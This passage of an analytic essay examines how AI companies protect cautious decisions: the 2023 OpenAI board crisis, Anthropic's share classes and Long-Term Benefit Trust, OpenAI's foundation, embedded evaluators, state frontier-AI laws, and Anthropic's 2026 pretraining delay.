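| Investors | Sue the directors | Months or years | The directors' legal duty was to the nonprofit's mission |

The directors' legal position hardly weakened. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, so the other three still formed a majority after Sutskever changed sides. They could have kept control of OpenAI indefinitely, but it might have had almost no staff. Toner told executives that even the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission, which was a defensible reading of a nonprofit's duty but a very poor way to persuade employees to stay.

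Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat much more credible. Suppose that staying is worth 100 to an employee if OpenAI recovers and 20 if it collapses, and that the best job elsewhere is worth 40. With p as the chance of recovery, the employee should stay if

20 + 80p > 40, so p > 25%

If Microsoft then offers a job worth 70, the employee should stay only if

20 + 80p > 70, so p > 62.5%

These numbers are invented, but they show why the offer mattered even to people who would have preferred to stay. Each new signature also made OpenAI look less likely to recover under the existing board, which gave the next person more reason to sign.

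Nobody can tell how many employees would have left. Signing required little of them, and they could sign in the hope of never having to leave. In his message to staff on 29 November, which OpenAI published, Altman wrote that the company had not lost a single employee or customer. The researchers who resigned on Friday had come back.

### Whether silence doomed the decision

The staff letter is the best evidence that it did. Employees wrote that the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations, despite many requests. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a similar complaint under oath in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, he couldn't get clear reasons from the directors and thought "jealousies" might be involved. *The Fall and Rise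 of Sam Altman* reports that executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the dismissal, resign, or watch the whole executive team quit. The executives were at least willing to present explaining the dismissal as an alternative to resigning.

While the directors kept quiet, other people explained the dismissal. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, McCauley testified that she and her colleagues heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees about an "evil coup". Vinod Khosla, an early investor, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'", a movement in which many people worry about dangerous AI. The New Yorker later reported that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, sent a journalist negative information about the board on Altman's behalf. Even Shear, whom the directors had just appointed, called the removal "handled very badly". When The Philadelphia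 Inquirer (2023) published its report on Monday, none of the four directors had responded to calls or emails.

But Murati and Sutskever, who knew the reasons best, also changed sides. Murati had supplied much of the evidence, and she texted Altman that the directors had taken her through all their reasons. Sutskever had written the memo. This suggests that a good explanation would not have been enough to keep people's support.

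They may have believed both that the dismissal was justified and that OpenAI would fall apart without Altman. Murati testified that the company had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). According to an account on SarkariForms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, said she signed the letter because she feared that everyone would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. A fuller statement from the board would not have removed that fear.

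Murati and Sutskever might never have faced that choice if the directors had explained themselves on Friday, before most of the staff had taken sides. Toner testified that Murati had a pivotal role in "legitimizing" the decision but showed no interest in telling her team how much she had contributed to it. In Toner's view, Murati was waiting for a wind to follow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". The criticism is partly fair, but it also shifts some of the blame away from the directors, who could have secured Murati's public support before they acted. Murati herself complained that they hadn't followed a process people could trust.

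Publishing the evidence would have exposed Murati as a source. Much of it was also secondhand, and Altman could have disputed the details one by one while the directors tried to find witnesses. The directors may have said so little partly because they couldn't yet prove their case. If so, the real mistake was dismissing him before they could prove it.

The rival explanation is that money and the threat of departures would have reversed the decision whatever the directors said. Fortune (2023) took this view, crediting the threatened loss of staff and Microsoft's job guarantee. The timing supports it, since investors wanted Altman back within a day of his removal. A detailed account of his conduct wouldn't have restored the value of their shares. Microsoft's share price fell by nearly 3% after the announcement, which gave Nadella a reason to settle matters before trading resumed on Monday.

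Employees' motives are harder to judge. Those who left for Microsoft would probably have lost the chance to sell their shares at an $86 billion company valuation, so resigning would have been a poor way to protect their wealth. Threatening to resign made more financial sense, if the threat worked. Sutskever testified that he wasn't worried about losing his own shares that weekend, but this is weak evidence because few people would admit to that worry under oath.

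I think the directors lost much of the staff by staying silent, but investors would have fought them anyway. Their best chance was probably before Friday, because a long explanation on Monday would have come too late. If they had secured a public commitment from Murati, warned Microsoft and obtained an investigator's report, they might have kept enough employees to make Microsoft's offer less dangerous.

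Murati and Sutskever, who worked with the staff every day, changed sides first. The three outside directors held out until they had negotiated terms. They had less to lose inside the company, and none of them seems to have made a career of sitting on corporate boards, so they would have been less afraid than most directors of the penalties that Srinivasan measured.

### The dispute over safety

The board did not give safety as a reason for the dismissal in its statement of 17 November. In December 2023 Toner told The Wall Street Journal that the dismissal was about a lack of trust, and she wrote separately that the directors had not wanted to slow down OpenAI's work. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, which interviewed dozens of witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, published in March 2024, the dismissal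 did not arise from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development.

In a May 2024 podcast, Toner complained that the directors had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She also said that Altman had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they couldn't judge how well those processes worked. Two members of the new board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, rejected her account. They pointed to WilmerHale's findings and wrote that they had found Altman highly forthcoming.

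Mira Murati testified under oath about one such incident at the 2026 trial. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports that Altman told Murati OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the company's deployment safety board, which reviews models before release. Murati testified that this was false, but she also described her concerns about Altman as "completely management related".

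Sutskever had included the same incident in his memo, relying on Murati's account, but he later became less sure of what had happened. In October 2025 he testified that he didn't know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the safety review, or whether Altman had been for or against one. He said the experience had taught him the importance of firsthand knowledge.

Altman told the court that the dismissal was an "incredible betrayal" and that the board had offered little justification for it, according to Quartz (2026). On 18 May the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, so the verdict didn't settle who was right.

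WilmerHale's conclusion and Toner's later account can both be true. OpenAI's directors could have lost trust in what Altman told them, including about safety reviews, without believing that any particular model was dangerous. David Schizer, a nonprofit expert whom Musk's lawyers paid $1,500 an hour, made a sound argument when he testified that a board should not accept a false claim about a safety review even if the model turns out to be safe.

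The review also warrants some caution, because OpenAI published only a summary and the committee overseeing the review consisted of Taylor and Summers, who owed their seats to the settlement. Still, the summary partly supports the old board. WilmerHale found that the board's statement had accurately described its reasons and that the board had acted within its authority. The firm also criticised the board for acting hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

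The dismissal was therefore only indirectly a cautionary decision. The directors were trying to protect their ability to oversee the company, which they would need for any later decision about risk. This was hard to defend in public because critics such as Khosla attacked them for being too cautious about AI, while employees who cared about safety had heard no safety reason to support them.

### What the directors obtained

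The settlement fell short of what the staff had demanded. Altman returned as chief executive, but neither he nor Brockman regained his board seat. D'Angelo stayed on the board, although the letter had called on every director to resign. Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Microsoft had wanted a seat but received only a non-voting observer. Altman also agreed to an independent investigation of the events.

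In March 2024, OpenAI announced several further changes:

- an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers
- a stronger policy on conflicts of interest
- a board committee on the company's mission and strategy
- three more directors, all with experience of leading or advising large organisations

The hotline addressed a weakness, since the complaints about Altman had reached the directors through private conversations and a disappearing email. Taylor also told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith (OODA Loop, 2024). This partly vindicated Toner and McCauley, but they had already given up their seats.

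The directors' most direct restraint on Altman, keeping him off the board, lasted less than four months. He rejoined on the day OpenAI announced the review's findings. Campbell testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. OpenAI dissolved both of its long-term safety teams during 2024. According to Murati, the problems with Altman's management continued after his return. The nonprofit kept its formal power to dismiss him, even after the 2025 restructuring, but any board considering it would now remember what happened to the directors who dismissed him in 2023.

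## Ownership, published rules and law as protection

A cautious decision is easier to keep if its opponents have no vote on it, if a published rule already calls for it, or if rivals must make the same choice. Anthropic's share structure blocks shareholder votes almost completely, but the founders can still change their minds. Published rules and outside evaluators make such a change easier to notice. State laws back up some of those rules, but none of these laws requires a company to delay a model. Anthropic has postponed training its next model until at least January 2027, which is an early test of these protections.

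### Anthropic's five kinds of share

In an ordinary company, a share carries both a vote and a claim on profits. Anthropic separated the two when it filed to go public on 26 October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of share.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
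| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most other matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats, intended for people with no financial stake in Anthropic. It chooses four of the company's seven directors, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a plan in which the trust would at first choose only one of five directors, then gain a majority as time passed or as Anthropic raised more money.

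The founders' power comes from a single Class F share. Its 50.1% stays the same however much new stock Anthropic issues, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains. The founders own far less of the business itself. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, and Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund. Their combined stake is therefore roughly

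(7 × 240 million) ÷ (846.8 million ÷ 0.05) ≈ 10%

Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. That would leave them with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the votes.

A hedge fund that bought every Class A share on the market would still lose a vote against Anthropic's founders. Amazon and Google can't vote their Class N shares. Shareholder campaigns like those that changed ExxonMobil's board and led to the removal of Danone's chief executive would fail at Anthropic as long as the founders agreed with one another.

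Shareholders can still apply pressure without a vote by selling their shares, and employees can do so by leaving. OpenAI's directors had legal control in 2023 but still gave way to their staff, and the trust's directors could face the same pressure if they ever dismissed Amodei.

The trust is also removed from decisions about particular models. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he hadn't seen an explicit requirement for executives to let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

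The four current trustees are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the group looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. The criticism is fair, although trustees who mainly choose directors may need to be good judges of people more than they need technical knowledge.

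### How the founders or the trust could lose control

The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their holding company for 90 days, so five would have to leave. A disagreement among the founders could weaken it much sooner. If no majority of them agrees on how to vote, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose this happens when 70% of Class A votes favour a director who wants faster releases. That director would also receive 70% of the Class F share's 50.1% of the vote, so the public shareholders would in effect have decided the election.

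The trust's share has no end date, but it is less clear who can override the trust. AI Lab Watch complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it under terms Anthropic hadn't published. Fortune (2026) reported in June, before the public filing, that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found no such power in the company's charter as of early October. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent. Any way for shareholders to dissolve the trust would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, which is not public. One of the trust's four board seats was also vacant, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

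Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, public investors can't abolish the trust by themselves, which protects cautious decisions from stock market pressure. But the trust is a weaker check on the founders, because Anthropic's employees might side with them, as OpenAI's did with Altman.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which gives their directors a good defence if a shareholder sues over a costly delay. However, Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce the directors' duty to the public, so a person harmed by a reckless release couldn't enforce it.

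OpenAI's stronger protection is its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, whose power over the company's directors doesn't depend on its 26% stake. Under the 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the safety thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

Sam Altman or someone he designates normally makes the release decision after an internal group has assessed the risks, and the committee would have to overrule him. The boards of the Foundation and the company still overlap heavily, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two partial exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee and sits only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in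 September 2026 with a non-voting observer's seat at the company.

This structure prevents investors from electing a new board, but OpenAI still needs their money. A critic quoted by Fortune said that if the structure made a listing difficult, he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement. The attorneys general could refuse, so the agreement is harder to undo than a company policy.

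### Whether unequal votes serve the long term

Founders who ask for extra votes usually argue that control lets them ignore short-term pressure. Critics reply that it mostly protects bad managers. The practice has become more common. Of the American companies that went public in 2025, 41% had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites.

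Ritter found that technology companies with unequal votes beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with equal votes trailed by 2.4 points. This is weak evidence that control makes founders far-sighted, because investors are more willing to accept unequal votes from the most promising companies. Investors may also have priced the shares lower at first because of the unequal votes, which would make later returns look better.

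Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, found signs of entrenchment. As the gap between insiders' votes and their ownership grew, chief executives received higher pay and more often made acquisitions that destroyed shareholder value. Anthropic's gap is already about 40 percentage points and will widen as the founders give their shares away. But the study judged managers by what they did for shareholders, and some delays that are bad for shareholders are good for the public. The voting control that lets insiders make wasteful acquisitions also lets them choose those delays.

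Control may also become less useful with time. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2018) found in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* that companies with unequal votes began with higher valuations than similar companies and lost this advantage over the following years. A founder's vision is presumably worth most while the company is young. Anthropic's Class F share could outlast that period by decades, since it depends on how many founders remain and has no fixed expiry date.

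None of these studies measured caution. The closest example is Google. Founder control protects a company from pressure by its shareholders but not by its rivals, and Google hurried out Bard even though its founders could not have lost a shareholder vote.

### Rules published before anyone needs them

A company that pauses under a rule it already had can explain to investors why it stopped when it did. OpenAI's Astra pause had this advantage because the relevant threshold dated from 2023. A good rule also states what must happen before work resumes, so analysts can estimate how long a delay will last and critics can tell whether the company ended it early.

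But a company that can rewrite its own rule will obey it only while rewriting it would cost more than obeying it. Suppose a developer expects a rewrite to cost $400 million in lost trust, resignations and bad publicity. It will accept a pause that costs $100 million, but it has a reason to change the rule if the pause costs $1 billion. The rule is therefore weakest when a model is most valuable, and the most valuable models are often the most capable and possibly the most dangerous. In February 2026, when Anthropic was in a very close race, it removed its pledge to stop training.

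Companies can make their published safety rules harder to rewrite by promising advance notice of changes or requiring approval from someone outside management. California's SB 53 does a little of this by law. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and to publish any important change, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer can still weaken its framework, but it must follow the old version until it does.

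### Evaluators inside the companies

A published rule is not much use if only the company knows whether the rule has been followed. Outside evaluators can help, depending on what they can see and publish. Anthropic and OpenAI both made agreements with evaluators in autumn 2026, and METR works with both companies.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

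OpenAI's four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI has the right to redact material and request delays. OpenAI has more such assessors than Anthropic, but METR's access at Anthropic sounds broader. A request for delay could matter a lot, because a warning about a model is much less useful after the model's release.

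Evaluators make it harder for critics to dismiss a delay as marketing, and harder for a company to claim that it has met a condition when it hasn't, but they can't stop a release. The comparison with bank examiners also overstates their independence, because a bank can't remove its examiners. An AI company that dislikes a report could decline to renew the agreement, and an evaluator may soften its criticism to keep its access.

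A legal requirement for evaluators would remove that weakness. Amodei writes that a White House accord on superintelligence calls for embedded evaluators across the industry, but an accord is easier to abandon than a law.

### What state laws require

Three states have passed laws on frontier AI. The details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

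| Law | In force from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to the other two, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

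The main duties in New York's law apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than 11 minutes, so the fine alone will hardly deter it. A public finding that the company broke its own safety rules might do more, particularly if it has shareholders who can sue.

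A legal duty on every competitor can also lower the cost of caution. In the earlier example, a three-month delay cost a developer $500 million in profit and saved its shareholders only $100 million in expected liability. Suppose $450 million of that lost profit came from customers switching to a rival. If the law made every rival wait too, the delay would cost the developer only $50 million, leaving its shareholders $50 million better off in expectation. The law would also protect its managers from accusations of falling behind.

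The three state laws do this for frameworks, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits, but not for delays, so when a company holds back a model, its competitors don't have to. Even a law that required delays would not cover every developer, and a fixed waiting period would hurt a company that had just finished a model more than a company still training one.

Congress could override the state laws with a weaker federal one, an option politicians in Washington have debated for some time. Lotz reported that Amodei wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling".

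### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

The second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 30 November 2026, sets out five principles for legislation:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models.
- Evaluators with access similar to an employee's would work inside the companies.
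- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human guidance. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor.
- The government could block the training or release of models that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety.

Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei wants the law to slow every developer at particular points instead.

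David Sacks, who had already questioned the companies' motives in September, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit.

The objection is strongest for testing and audits, because much of their cost doesn't depend on a company's size. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue from a developer earning $50 billion and 10% from one earning $500 million. Large companies could also lobby over which organisations received licences to test their models.

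The argument that Amodei's proposals would protect leading companies is weaker for the speed limit and the power to block training. Those rules would bind the most advanced developers first, and rivals could use the time to catch up. A company that wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to ask for them. But Amodei has published only principles, and who benefits would depend on the thresholds and exemptions in an actual bill.

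### Anthropic's delay

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pre-training its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy the model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety projects.

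*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over Chinese models. A commenter on the post added that moving researchers to safety work is a separate disadvantage, and it may well last longer than the delay.

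Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei's proposed law would require a wait four to six times as long. The difference illustrates how competition limits voluntary caution, since he is willing to wait much longer if rivals have to wait too.

After a close reading of Anthropic's filing, Mowshowitz concluded in October that the company would accept evaluators but wouldn't pace itself unless the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic was delaying a model on its own. Altman and Greg Brockman expressed some of the same views in an essay published the same day, which proposed shared safety standards and limits on how intelligent AI systems should become.

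Investors may already have known about the delay. On 19 November, the first day of trading, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed a pre-training delay in its prospectus and had warned that safety measures could slow its revenue growth. This is probably the same delay, although the prospectus emphasised theft and Amodei's essay also emphasised alignment. If so, the disclosure largely dispels the suspicion that Anthropic hid its caution until it had the shareholders' money, although a disclosure in a long prospectus attracts less attention than an essay by the chief executive.

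### How the market received it

By the time of the essay, Anthropic had finished its share offering. It raised $119.5 billion, including a private sale alongside the public one (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*), and expected to keep about $117 billion after fees and expenses (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Mowshowitz calculated that it already had $131 billion before the offering. Adding the $117 billion brings the total to about $248 billion, or roughly 31% of the about $800 billion he counts in computing commitments.

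That money should protect a delay of a few weeks at least as well as the founders' votes do. Anthropic doesn't need to persuade new investors in January, so a threat to withhold funds would have little effect. Suppliers have more influence. Google bought about $10 billion of shares in the private sale, which halved the further financing Anthropic could request from it to $10 billion.

The shares had been unsteady before the announcement. They fell on their second day of trading, closing at $88.91, about 7% above the offering price, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). They then jumped on the news of the delay, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026).

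This episode doesn't establish that investors reward caution. The shares had traded on only six earlier days, far too few for a reliable event study. The delay also affected a model that Anthropic hadn't begun to pre-train, while its existing products stayed on sale, so analysts had little reason to cut their forecasts for the next few months. Nolan's headline described a pause on the model's release, but Anthropic had postponed the start of training. Holding back a finished model from customers would be a harder test of whether investors reward caution.

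Analysts have published little opinion on the delay so far. Analysts at the banks that sell a company's shares customarily wait 25 days after an offering before publishing, so the first notes from Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley should appear around mid-December. Before the filing, analysts at PitchBook (2026) treated founder control and the trust's status as open questions that could move their governance score from 8.0 to anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5. They now know the founders kept control, and their next notes could show whether they consider that a strength.

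Rules and law give the delay almost no protection. No state requires it, and Anthropic's current safety policy calls for a delay only while its leaders think the company is ahead and the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic hasn't published a measurable version of the "higher standard" it wants to reach. When training begins, METR's staff may be the only outsiders who can tell whether Anthropic has met that standard or has just waited six weeks.
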